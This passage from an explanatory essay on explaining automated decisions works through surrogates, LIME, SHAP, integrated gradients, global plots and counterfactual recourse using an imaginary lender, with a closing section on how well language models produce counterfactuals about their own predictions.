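Suppose an analyst can see the imaginary lender's outputs but not its formula, and fits an additive surrogate with no pair term. Giving equal weight to the four kinds of applicant, the best fit is:

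surrogate score = 15 + 20·I + 20·D

| Income | Debt | Lender's score | Surrogate's score | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 20 | 15 | Refuse |
| High | High | 30 | 35 | Refuse |
| Low | Low | 30 | 35 | Refuse |
| High | Low | 60 | 55 | Approve |

The surrogate matches every decision, and its scores are never more than 5 points off. It explains about 89% of the variance in the lender's scores (its squared errors add up to 100, and the squared distances of the lender's scores from their average of 35 add up to 900). Many reviewers would be satisfied with those results.

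Yet the surrogate is wrong about how the lender treats debt. The surrogate's formula adds 20 points for low debt, whatever the applicant's income. The lender's formula adds 30 points if the applicant's income is high and only 10 if it is low. The surrogate has averaged the two, so the fact that its decisions match the lender's does not establish that it calculates them in the same way.

A surrogate can use different features from the original. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race, which the original never considers. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistakenly inferred the original's features from a surrogate's when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. If Rudin is right, the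 surrogate could not establish that race was an input to COMPAS, but COMPAS could still produce worse results for Black defendants.

### Fidelity near the threshold

The lender's surrogate matched every decision partly because no applicant scored close to the threshold of 50. If the lender lowered the threshold to 33, its own formula would still refuse the two kinds of applicant who score 30, but the surrogate would approve them because it gives them 35. The two formulas would then agree on 50% of decisions instead of 100%, although neither had changed and the surrogate still explained 89% of the variance.

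In a real portfolio, easy cases can hide this weakness. If 900 of 1,000 applications were far from the threshold and 100 were close to it, a surrogate that matched all of the easy decisions but only 60 of the close ones would have an overall fidelity of 96%. It would still be wrong for 40% of the applicants near the threshold. A small difference in score changes the outcome for these applicants, and they may be the most likely to challenge a refusal.

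An organisation should therefore report fidelity near the threshold as well as on average. It should define "near" before seeing the results and state how many cases fell in that range, since a perfect match on six applications proves very little.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. If the analyst's sample had contained no applicants with both a high income and low debt, the best additive fit would have been 20 + 10·I + 10·D. This surrogate matches the lender's scores for the other three kinds of applicant exactly, so its measured fidelity would be perfect. But for applicants with both a high income and low debt, it would predict a score of 40 and a refusal, although the lender scores them at 60 and approves the loan.

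### LIME: a surrogate for one output

A surrogate may do better if it only has to imitate the model around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, *local interpretable model-agnostic explanations* (LIME). It needs no access to the model's workings and has five steps:

1. Create many altered versions of the input, for instance by removing words from a text.
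2. Run each version through the model and record the output.
3. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original input.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with only a few features, so that it matches the outputs as well as possible, with close versions counting for more.
5. Report the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

The fit in step 4 minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs. The weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Increasing σ makes the explanation less local and more like a global surrogate.

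The refused applicant with a high income and high debt shows how much this setting can matter. There are only four possible inputs, so no random sampling is necessary. Suppose that the original application has a weight of 1, and that each changed feature multiplies the weight by the fraction in the first column:

| Weight kept per changed feature | Points for high income | Points for low debt |
|---|---|---|
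| All of it | 20 | 20 |
| One half | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| One tenth | 11.8 | 28.2 |

For this applicant, the lender's formula gives 10 points for high income and would give another 30 for low debt. The most local fit comes close to both figures, so it explains this refusal much better than the global surrogate does. But an applicant could be told that income and debt matter equally, or that debt matters more than twice as much, depending on how local the fit is, and that setting would probably not be in the letter. With a complex model, making the fit more local also leaves fewer samples with much influence on the result.

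LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The developers of such a model could confirm the fault by checking the data, without having to trust LIME's coefficients.

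Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important patches can't explain why. And if the model's behaviour is sharply curved even near the original input, a straight-line fit may not be faithful there. They suggest estimating the fit's faithfulness on the sampled inputs and showing the user that estimate.

According to The Burden of Proof, people rarely measure the gap between the simple model and the model it explains, and a standard LIME chart does not show it. The essay gives the example of an imaginary medical model with a curved boundary between low and high risk. LIME replaces the curve with a straight line, and any patient who falls between the line and the curve gets an explanation that points to the wrong result. A buyer who receives LIME charts should ask for the local fidelity, the closeness setting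 and how the supplier generated the samples.

Other methods divide a model's output among its features without relying on a single fitted line. The best known uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory.

### Can a simpler explanation ever be exact?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a substantially simpler surrogate must differ from the original model somewhere. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Let f be the model and g the explanation. If

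K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the computer used as the yardstick, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f. That would make f as simple as g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem treats an explanation as a function that imitates the model on every possible input. It does not apply to narrower statements, such as "the model never uses the applicant's postcode", which can be short and exactly true. It also measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs, not by the model's apparent size, and no general procedure can find that program. If a network with a million parameters had learned only the lender's formula, one line could explain it perfectly.

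The theorem also doesn't establish how many inputs the surrogate and the model differ on, or whether those inputs would ever occur. A surrogate could match the model on every application a lender will receive and still differ on one that nobody submits.

Whether a simple model can be exact also depends on which output needs explaining. The rule "Approve only applicants with a high income and low debt" reproduces all of the imaginary lender's decisions and is simpler than the scoring formula. It can be exact because it does not have to reproduce the scores.

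Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This goes further than the central theorem supports, because an error on one input in a billion might well be negligible in practice. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands. But deployers can interpret and use an output, as the article requires, without a complete copy of the model.

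The result gives some support to local methods. For surrogates of a given size, the best one's worst-case error is no larger over a small region than over all inputs. Rao also argues that a local explanation can stay very short as the region grows, but the proof leaves out the information needed to store the model's outputs across the region, so this stronger claim looks doubtful.

A lender has to measure how good its own surrogate is, because no theorem can establish this. A lender with the 1,000 applications described earlier could claim that its surrogate matched 96% of the model's decisions overall and 60% of those near the threshold. That would justify using the surrogate as a rough guide to the model's behaviour on similar applications, but would not establish that the two had the same reasons for any particular refusal. The lender would need to check the surrogate's reasons against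 the model before putting them in a letter.

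## What do feature attributions measure?

LIME gets its scores from a small surrogate model, but most other feature attribution methods work directly with the original model. They compare its output for one case with its output for a baseline and divide the difference among the features. The resulting scores look like points on a scorecard, although the model may not contain any such points.

The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that 81% of those using AI used some explainability method. General rankings of feature importance were the most common (72%), followed by SHAP (64%), and over half of firms used three or more methods. These figures may be out of date, since the Bank and the FCA have published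 a 2026 edition.

### Sharing out a score

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. It starts with the baseline's values, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each switch.

The order of the switches matters if features interact. Take the imaginary lender's approved applicant, who has a high income and low debt, and use someone with a low income and high debt as the baseline. The score has to rise from 20 to 60:

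| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +10 | +30 |
| Debt first | +30 | +10 |
| Average | +20 | +20 |

A feature's *Shapley value* is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. Here, income and debt each get 10 of the 20 points given for having both a high income and low debt.

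For any number of features, the formula is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of feature j, d is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. If the baseline is a population, v(S) is the model's average output over that population. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before feature j. With two features, it is always one half.

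Shapley values always add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. In the example, 20 + 20 = 60 − 20. This property, called *efficiency* or *completeness*, puts the attributions in the same units as the output and lets an analyst combine related features by adding their scores. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* did this by summing the scores of all features derived from the same signal. Averaged scores would not have added up to the difference between the output and the baseline.

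Popoola and Sheppard (2026) list three more properties in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Features that always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Shapley's rule is the only one with all four properties. That is a good argument for using it to divide a total, but dividing a total may not answer the reader's question.

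Exact calculation requires much more computation as features are added, because 20 features form more than a million sets. Most software therefore samples some of the orders or sets and averages the results, so two runs can give slightly different scores. Decision trees are an exception because their structure allows a variant of SHAP to calculate exact values, even for models that combine many trees. This matters in finance, where boosted trees made up 32% of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey. Another variant, FastSHAP, trains a neural network to predict the scores, which saves time but adds the network's errors.

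An exact value is exact only for the chosen baseline.

### Compared with whom?

The refused applicant has a high income and high debt, and scores 30. The table gives this applicant's Shapley values against four baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 20 | +10 | 0 |
| High income, low debt | 60 | 0 | −30 |
| Low income, low debt | 30 | +20 | −20 |
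| All four kinds of applicant, equally weighted | 35 | +7.5 | −12.5 |

When the applicant is compared with someone who has a low income and high debt, the applicant's income raises the score by 10 and their debt makes no difference, so a clerk who had only that row could find no reason for the refusal. When the applicant is compared with someone who has a high income and low debt, their income makes no difference and their debt lowers the score by 30. The model, applicant and method are the same in both rows, but the main reason differs.

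Both rows are correct. One explains why the applicant scored 10 points more than one person, and the other why the applicant scored 30 points less than another. If the baseline is a single case, any feature that has the same value for the applicant and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

People who were approved seem the most natural comparison when explaining a refusal. The commentary on Regulation B in effect accepts two baselines, applicants who only just passed and all applicants, and in this example debt ranks first under both. With dozens of features, the two baselines will often give different rankings, and a lender that had not fixed its baseline in advance could pick whichever produced the letter it was more comfortable sending.

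Attributions measured against a population baseline also change when the population changes. If a recession left the lender with only low-income, high-debt applicants to compare against, the refused applicant's scores would change from +7.5 and −12.5 to +10 and 0, even though the model was the same. Reproducing an attribution later therefore requires a record of the baseline data as well as the model version.

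Converting attributions to percentages removes even more information. An analyst could ignore the signs in the table's last row and report that income accounted for 37.5% of the influence and debt for 62.5%. The applicant could not tell from those figures that income had counted in their favour.

### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. The method moves every feature in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in that feature:

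IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, α goes from 0 to 1 along the line from x′ to x, and ∂f/∂xⱼ is the gradient of the model f for feature j. In practice, software takes the average over a limited number of steps.

We can apply this to the lender's formula by treating I and D as if they could take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for debt is then 10 + 20·I. On the line from the high-income, low-debt baseline to the refused applicant, I stays at 1, so the gradient is 30 throughout. D falls from 1 to 0, so debt's attribution is −30, the same as its Shapley value.

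Integrated gradients and Shapley's rule agree on every row of the table only because the formula is so simple. They disagree for a model that computes x²y, with a baseline of x = y = 0 and an input of x = y = 1. Integrated gradients attributes two thirds of the output to x and one third to y, while Shapley's rule attributes half to each. Both sets of attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the change in output from the baseline.

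*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes the two principles behind integrated gradients. *Sensitivity* requires a non-zero score for a feature if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output, and a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. *Implementation invariance* requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they were built differently. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) regard such rules as meaningful sanity checks but object that they do not define a correct explanation.

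Developers often use a baseline of all zeros, or a black image for pictures. This is convenient, but for a lender it means comparing every applicant with someone who has no income and no debt. A zero baseline can also cause technical problems. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* describes a network that judges whether a proposed solution satisfies a set of constraints. An all-zero baseline would have been exactly on the boundary between yes and no, where gradients may be less reliable, so the researchers set some inputs to 0.1.

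The method does not suit decision trees. A tree's output is flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Views of the whole model

Validators often rank features by averaging the absolute values of their local SHAP scores. This ranking can hide how a feature affects the output, as it did in Jung and Bracke's mortgage models. Several other methods start from the whole model instead of local scores.

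*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst shuffles that feature's values among the cases, for example by giving each applicant someone else's income, and runs the model again. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, the feature's importance is 6 percentage points. The analyst must know the true results to calculate this. If the model uses two features that carry nearly the same information, shuffling either one alone may reduce accuracy only slightly, so both can look unimportant.

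A *partial dependence* plot shows how the model's average output changes as one feature changes. The analyst gives every applicant the same value of that feature, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. If the lender's four kinds of applicant are weighted equally, the average score is 25 when everyone is given high debt and 45 when everyone is given low debt, so the plot rises by 20 points.

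Low debt adds either 10 or 30 points to an applicant's score, depending on income, so no applicant's score changes by the average of 20. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot draws a separate line for each case, so it would show both changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that these plots can reveal interactions that the average hides. If the lines are parallel, the feature's effect does not depend on other features.

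Partial dependence and ICE plots can require outputs for people who do not exist, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of credit history. An *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plot reduces this problem. The analyst divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, the analyst measures how the output changes when only that feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages along the range to draw the curve. Each case moves only a short distance from its real value, so the combinations of features remain fairly realistic.

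### When features move together

SHAP has the same difficulty with unrealistic combinations. If the baseline is a population, the software has to fill in values for the features it has not yet switched to the applicant's. The *marginal* version, also called interventional, draws these values from the whole population. The *conditional* version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features already switched.

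Both versions are called SHAP. Popoola and Sheppard define it with the conditional average, while *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the marginal one. A feature can get a nonzero score under one version and zero under the other.

Suppose the lender records applicants' sex but its formula ignores it. One month, all the applicants have high debt. Half are men with high incomes, who score 30, and half are women with low incomes, who score 20. The average is 25, and each woman's attributions are:

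| Version | Income | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −5 | 0 |
| Conditional | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The conditional version divides the attribution between sex and income, because knowing that an applicant is a woman is enough to predict that she will score 20. The marginal version gives sex an attribution of zero, because changing sex alone never changes the score.

The marginal version therefore seems better for finding which features a formula uses. But it also depends on how the model treats combinations of feature values that never occur. Günther and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which two features are always equal. Someone could alter the model's behaviour on the impossible combinations to get different SHAP values without changing any prediction for a real case.

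Suppose half of all applicants have a high income and low debt, and the other half have a low income and high debt. The lender's formula gives the first group 60 and the second 20, and so does the formula 20 + 40·I, which ignores debt. For an approved applicant, marginal SHAP gives income and debt +10 each under the lender's formula, but +20 and 0 under the other one. Conditional SHAP gives +10 each under both. A supplier could therefore remove debt from the marginal SHAP explanation by swapping one formula for the other, without changing any decision.

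The conditional version avoids the impossible combinations, but it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. With many features, that estimate can introduce errors of its own.

### A zero for a protected trait

If the lender had lowered its threshold to 25 in the month when every applicant had high debt, it would have approved every man and refused every woman. That difference would have come entirely from income. The marginal attribution for sex would still, correctly, have been zero for every applicant, because the formula never uses sex.

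A zero attribution to a protected trait is therefore no evidence of fair treatment, as McDermid and colleagues cautioned about the ventilator networks. The lender would learn much more by counting how many men and women it approves, which needs no explanation method.

A zero attribution can also come from the choice of baseline. If a different lender deducted 15 points from every woman's score, comparing one woman with another would give sex an attribution of zero. A reviewer who saw only that comparison would miss the direct discrimination.

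A non-zero score also does not establish that a model discriminates. The women's conditional score of −2.5 came from a formula that ignores sex. Haufe and colleagues add that a model may use a protected trait to remove irrelevant variation from another feature, so a high score for that trait needs investigation before anyone draws a conclusion.

Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because the answer depends on causal assumptions that observed data cannot supply. Attributions can still prompt useful questions. In their hypothetical example, two loan applicants differ only in protected group and both are approved, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. Comparing attributions might reveal that difference, which approval rates alone would not show.

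### Attributions are not causes

Attributions describe a model's calculation, and a feature can matter to the calculation without having anything to do with the outcome the model predicts.

Suppose a faulty scale reads too low by a random amount, and a second instrument records the error. A model can recover a person's true weight exactly by adding the error to the reading. If the error is usually zero but is 3 kg today, SHAP gives it an attribution of +3, even though the error is unrelated to the person's true weight and doesn't affect it.

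Haufe and colleagues use the term *suppressor variable* for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to determine whether a reading is high. Age then gets a share of the attribution, and a doctor could easily conclude that the disease is related to age.

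One proposed minimum test for feature attribution methods is the *statistical association property*. A method passes if every feature with a significant non-zero score is statistically associated with the outcome. SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots all fail.

An attribution of +3 is still a reasonable description of the model's arithmetic, because the model of the scale does add the error to the reading. But saying that the model "uses the error" can mislead. If the error grew by 1 kg, the reading would fall by 1 kg, and the model's output would stay the same.

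An attribution of −30 to debt, like the points on a scorecard, does not establish that debt causes default or that paying off a loan would make an applicant a safer borrower, because both claims require evidence about borrowers.

### How much can a reader infer?

A feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the model's output. In the lender's formula, the refused applicant's debt gets an attribution of zero against the low-income, high-debt baseline, but low debt would add 30 points and win approval. Yet people often read attributions as predictions about the model. They take a zero to mean that the feature does not matter, and a positive score to mean that a higher value would raise the output.

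*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects every method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. When features do not interact, a linear method gives each one the score it would get on its own.

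A model whose only feature is income shows the problem with completeness. Suppose the baseline score is 20 and the applicant's score is 30. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be +10. The score may rise steadily from the baseline income to the applicant's, or it may rise to 40 and then fall steadily to 30 at the applicant's income. A small increase in income would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second, but the attribution is +10 in both.

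Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a test. A user sees only the attributions and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. For each behaviour, the user's success is the lowest chance of a correct decision across all the models being considered. Tossing a coin gives a 50% chance for either behaviour. The theorem shows that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing.

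The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, where a single training example is enough. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to combine almost any behaviour near the applicant with almost any behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

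This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that attributions are wrong half the time for a particular bank's model. But in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods can also fail on average. As a real example of the risky inference, they cite researchers studying clinical trials who concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The Shapley values could not establish that conclusion, though it may have been true.

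They propose running the model repeatedly with the feature changed and looking at the results. For a very small change, the plain gradient at the applicant's own values is also more reliable than SHAP, because it does not depend on a distant baseline.

Günther and colleagues use a weaker standard. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the reader could not already rule out from the output alone, even if it answers no particular question. They prove that marginal SHAP is uninformative even in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other cases in tiny regions and give them any predictions without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

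The result even covers additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution in an additive model exactly. An applicant who earns £30,000 learns only what £30,000 contributed relative to the average. Without a limit on how jagged the curve can be, £30,001 could contribute something completely different. The same problem remains after any finite number of explanations.

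SHAP becomes informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight compartments, so it cannot isolate every case, and the outcome for one applicant restricts the possible outcomes for others. A depth limit of 100 also qualifies, although it allows about 10³⁰ compartments. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries in that case.

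The theorems by Günther and colleagues apply to tabular data whose features can vary freely, and to SHAP values calculated without error. They concern what a reader can conclude with certainty, so an explanation that fails the test may still be a useful hint. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions can help with debugging and exploring data, but object to relying on them in high-risk settings where the recipient knows nothing else about the model. A supplier of SHAP charts could partly answer that objection by also reporting the depth of the model's trees, or tests of how quickly the output changes around typical cases.

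The lender is in a stronger position because it knows its whole formula. It could tell an examiner that debt lowered the refused applicant's score by 12.5 points relative to the average of the four kinds of applicant, and by 30 relative to someone it would have approved. Debt is the largest negative factor in both comparisons, which is good support for giving "level of debt" as the principal reason. But to find out how much low debt would raise this applicant's score, the lender has to rerun the application with low debt. The score then rises from 30 to 60, so the figure of −12.5 does not measure that effect.

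## What can a person be told about changing the outcome?

The refused application passes when the lender reruns it with low debt, so the lender can tell the applicant, "If your debt had been low and everything else the same, we would have approved your loan." This is a counterfactual explanation. The applicant will probably also read it as advice, but it is much less reliable as advice because paying off debt takes time and can change other parts of a person's finances, and the lender may be using a different model by then.

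### The search for the nearest approved application

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations explain automated decisions by giving people counterfactuals, without describing how the model works. In their example, a lender tells someone with a recorded income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. If that person actually earns £46,000, they know to dispute the income record.

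To find a counterfactual, software looks for an altered input x′ that is close to the real input x but gives the desired output y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model. The first term penalises x′ for missing the desired output y′, and d penalises it for being far from the real input. The software raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, which fits a model's parameters to fixed data, this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts one person's data.

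The search for a counterfactual can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on it once. Checking that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, because it requires ruling out every nearer input.

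Lowering the debt is the only change that would get the refused applicant approved, so that applicant has only one counterfactual. An applicant with both a low income and high debt scores 20, and improving either feature alone would raise the score to 30, which is still too low for approval. The nearest approved application differs in both features, so a letter that mentioned only debt would be wrong.

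### Which change is smallest?

With amounts instead of yes-or-no features, the answer depends on how the software measures distance. Imagine a second lender that approves anyone whose income minus half their debt is at least £25,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000 falls £5,000 short. Each of these changes would be just enough:

| How the software measures distance | Nearest change that leads to approval |
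|---|---|
| Adds up the changes in pounds | Raise income by £5,000 |
| Squares the changes in pounds, then adds them up | Raise income by £4,000 and cut debt by £2,000 |
| Divides each change by how much that feature typically varies (£8,000 for income, £20,000 for debt), then adds them up | Cut debt by £10,000 |

All three counterfactuals are valid, and each is the nearest by a different measure. The applicant would see only one and could not tell that a technical setting had determined which.

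Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with the third measure. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to produce counterfactuals that are easier to read because they alter only a few features.

A poorly chosen distance measure can suggest impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7, unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, which no student could achieve. With their preferred measure, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from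 18.3 to 34.9.

The same test showed that the network used race. The nearest counterfactuals for the Black students included changing their race to white, while those for the white students, from the same network, changed only the exam score. A counterfactual that omits race is therefore not evidence that the model ignores race.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, since the nearest may not be the most useful. This helps, but someone still has to choose which to show, and a lender could leave out embarrassing ones without saying anything false.

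### Why debt can have an attribution of zero and still change the decision

Low debt would have doubled the refused applicant's score, yet their debt had an attribution of zero against the low-income, high-debt baseline. These results are consistent because they come from different comparisons. The attribution explains the difference between the applicant's 30 points and the baseline's 20, and both scores are for people with high debt. The counterfactual compares the applicant's 30 points with the 60 they would have scored with the same high income and low debt.

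The two calculations can also produce the same number if the baseline is the counterfactual. With a baseline of high income and low debt, debt's attribution is −30, and the applicant would gain 30 points from low debt. An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision should get the counterfactual, because to interpret an attribution they would need to know which baseline the lender used.

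### When a counterfactual is poor advice

*Recourse* is advice that a person can act on to overturn a decision. A counterfactual can fail as recourse because it calls for a change that is impossible, such as becoming younger, or that takes years, such as earning a degree. Developers can set the software to keep such features fixed or change them in only one direction, but they have to decide which features to restrict.

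A counterfactual also holds everything else fixed, while real actions have side effects. Suppose the refused applicant sells their work van to pay off their debt. If their income then drops from high to low, their score will return to 30 and the lender will refuse them again. Side effects can also help. An applicant with a low income and high debt might find a better-paid job and use the extra money to clear the debt, making both of the changes they need through one action.

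Predicting these effects requires a *causal model*, an account of which features influence which others. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use one, because accurate causal models are hard to build and counterfactuals can help someone find errors in their data without them. They acknowledge that side effects may make counterfactuals less useful as a guide to future behaviour.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes counterfactuals from two kinds of causal advice. *Causal recourse* is the easiest action that will probably change the model's output, taking the action's side effects into account. *Improvement-focused recourse* is the easiest action that will probably make the person qualified, which for a borrower would mean able to repay.

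Their example is a model that screens applicants for programming jobs. It favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could install a tool that generates GitHub activity every day, which would improve their score but not their programming. If many people did this, the activity would stop predicting skill, and the next version of the model might give it no weight, in which case the advice would no longer help applicants.

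König and colleagues prove that advice can fail in this way if it depends on features that are effects of being qualified, or tells people to change them. They recommend advising people to act only on causes of being qualified. The lender would then need evidence that cutting debt makes borrowers more likely to repay before advising people to do it.

### How often advice survives an update

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice fails after retraining. They trained models on one set of data, generated advice for people who got an unfavourable result, and retrained the models on a second set. They then counted how much of the advice would still lead to an unfavourable result. The table gives failure rates for advice from Wachter and colleagues' method:

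| Change in the data | Logistic regression (a simple linear model) | Random forest (many decision trees) | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| School results, Jordan to Kuwait | 66.0% | 76.5% | 57.1% |
| German credit data, before and after correction | 3.9% | 36.8% | 23.7% |

A model's accuracy did not show whether the advice would still work after retraining. The logistic regression for bail was 94% accurate before retraining and 95% afterwards, yet almost all of the advice failed. No type of model was reliably safer. Replacing data on Jordanian pupils with data on Kuwaiti pupils is a more drastic change than most lenders would make, but correcting faulty credit data is routine.

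Rawal and colleagues could test causal recourse only on the credit data, because they had no causal model for the other two datasets. None of the causal advice failed for logistic regression, but 96% of it failed for the random forest. Knowing how a person's features affect one another therefore does not seem to protect advice from a change in the model. Rawal and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that advice asking for smaller changes is more likely to fail. A search for the nearest counterfactual tends to stop just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so even a small shift in that boundary can invalidate the advice.

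Whether a counterfactual remains valid also depends on the type of model update. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested counterfactuals from eight methods against the same eight kinds of model change, using small neural networks and four datasets. On breast cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after small random changes to the network's parameters, but only 50% did after retraining on the same data from a new random starting point. A lender could therefore invalidate advice it has already given by retraining its model, even with no new data.

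Results were better on credit data. For the method that required the smallest changes, an average of 94.7% of counterfactuals remained valid across all eight kinds of change on home equity loan data, compared with 58.5% on the cancer data. Another method, RobX, kept at least 99.4% valid on every dataset but required larger changes. On the loan data, its stricter setting would have required 43% more change from applicants than its ordinary setting, without making the counterfactuals more robust.

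Advice can stop working even if the model stays the same, because people's circumstances change while they follow it. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated this with loan data in which incomes followed a trend over time. Non-causal advice worked for 92% of people at first, 46% ten time steps later and 13% after fifty. The steps do not correspond to months, so these figures don't show how long real loan advice would keep working. A method that forecast the trend still worked for 72% of people after fifty steps, although its results varied widely between runs.

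### Asking a language model what would change its answer

A language model can write a counterfactual about its own decision in seconds, without a search. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such counterfactuals are right. They gave seven models simple tasks, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Because the tasks had so few features, the researchers could run every possible input and find the true nearest counterfactual for each case.

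When Mayne and colleagues asked simply for a counterfactual on the income task, 97% of the answers changed the model's prediction, but they often altered the input far more than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, when OpenAI's o3 was asked what would have made it predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house the data allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an answer is valid, but a seller learns almost nothing from it about what a prediction above $1.5 million requires.

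When the models were prompted for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, only 36% of their answers on the income task altered it. The suggested changes were usually too small. Across all tasks, the models found an exact nearest counterfactual 15% of the time. An applicant who made the suggested change could therefore still be refused.

Those models are now old, and larger models seem to do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, also from older families, to edit film reviews so that the models' own verdicts would flip. The smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. But changing a verdict by swapping "dull" for "engaging" is much easier than finding the exact income at which a decision changes.

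Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the words behind their verdict before editing them. The largest Qwen model's edits then became more plausible, as they overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but less faithful, as the model's success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

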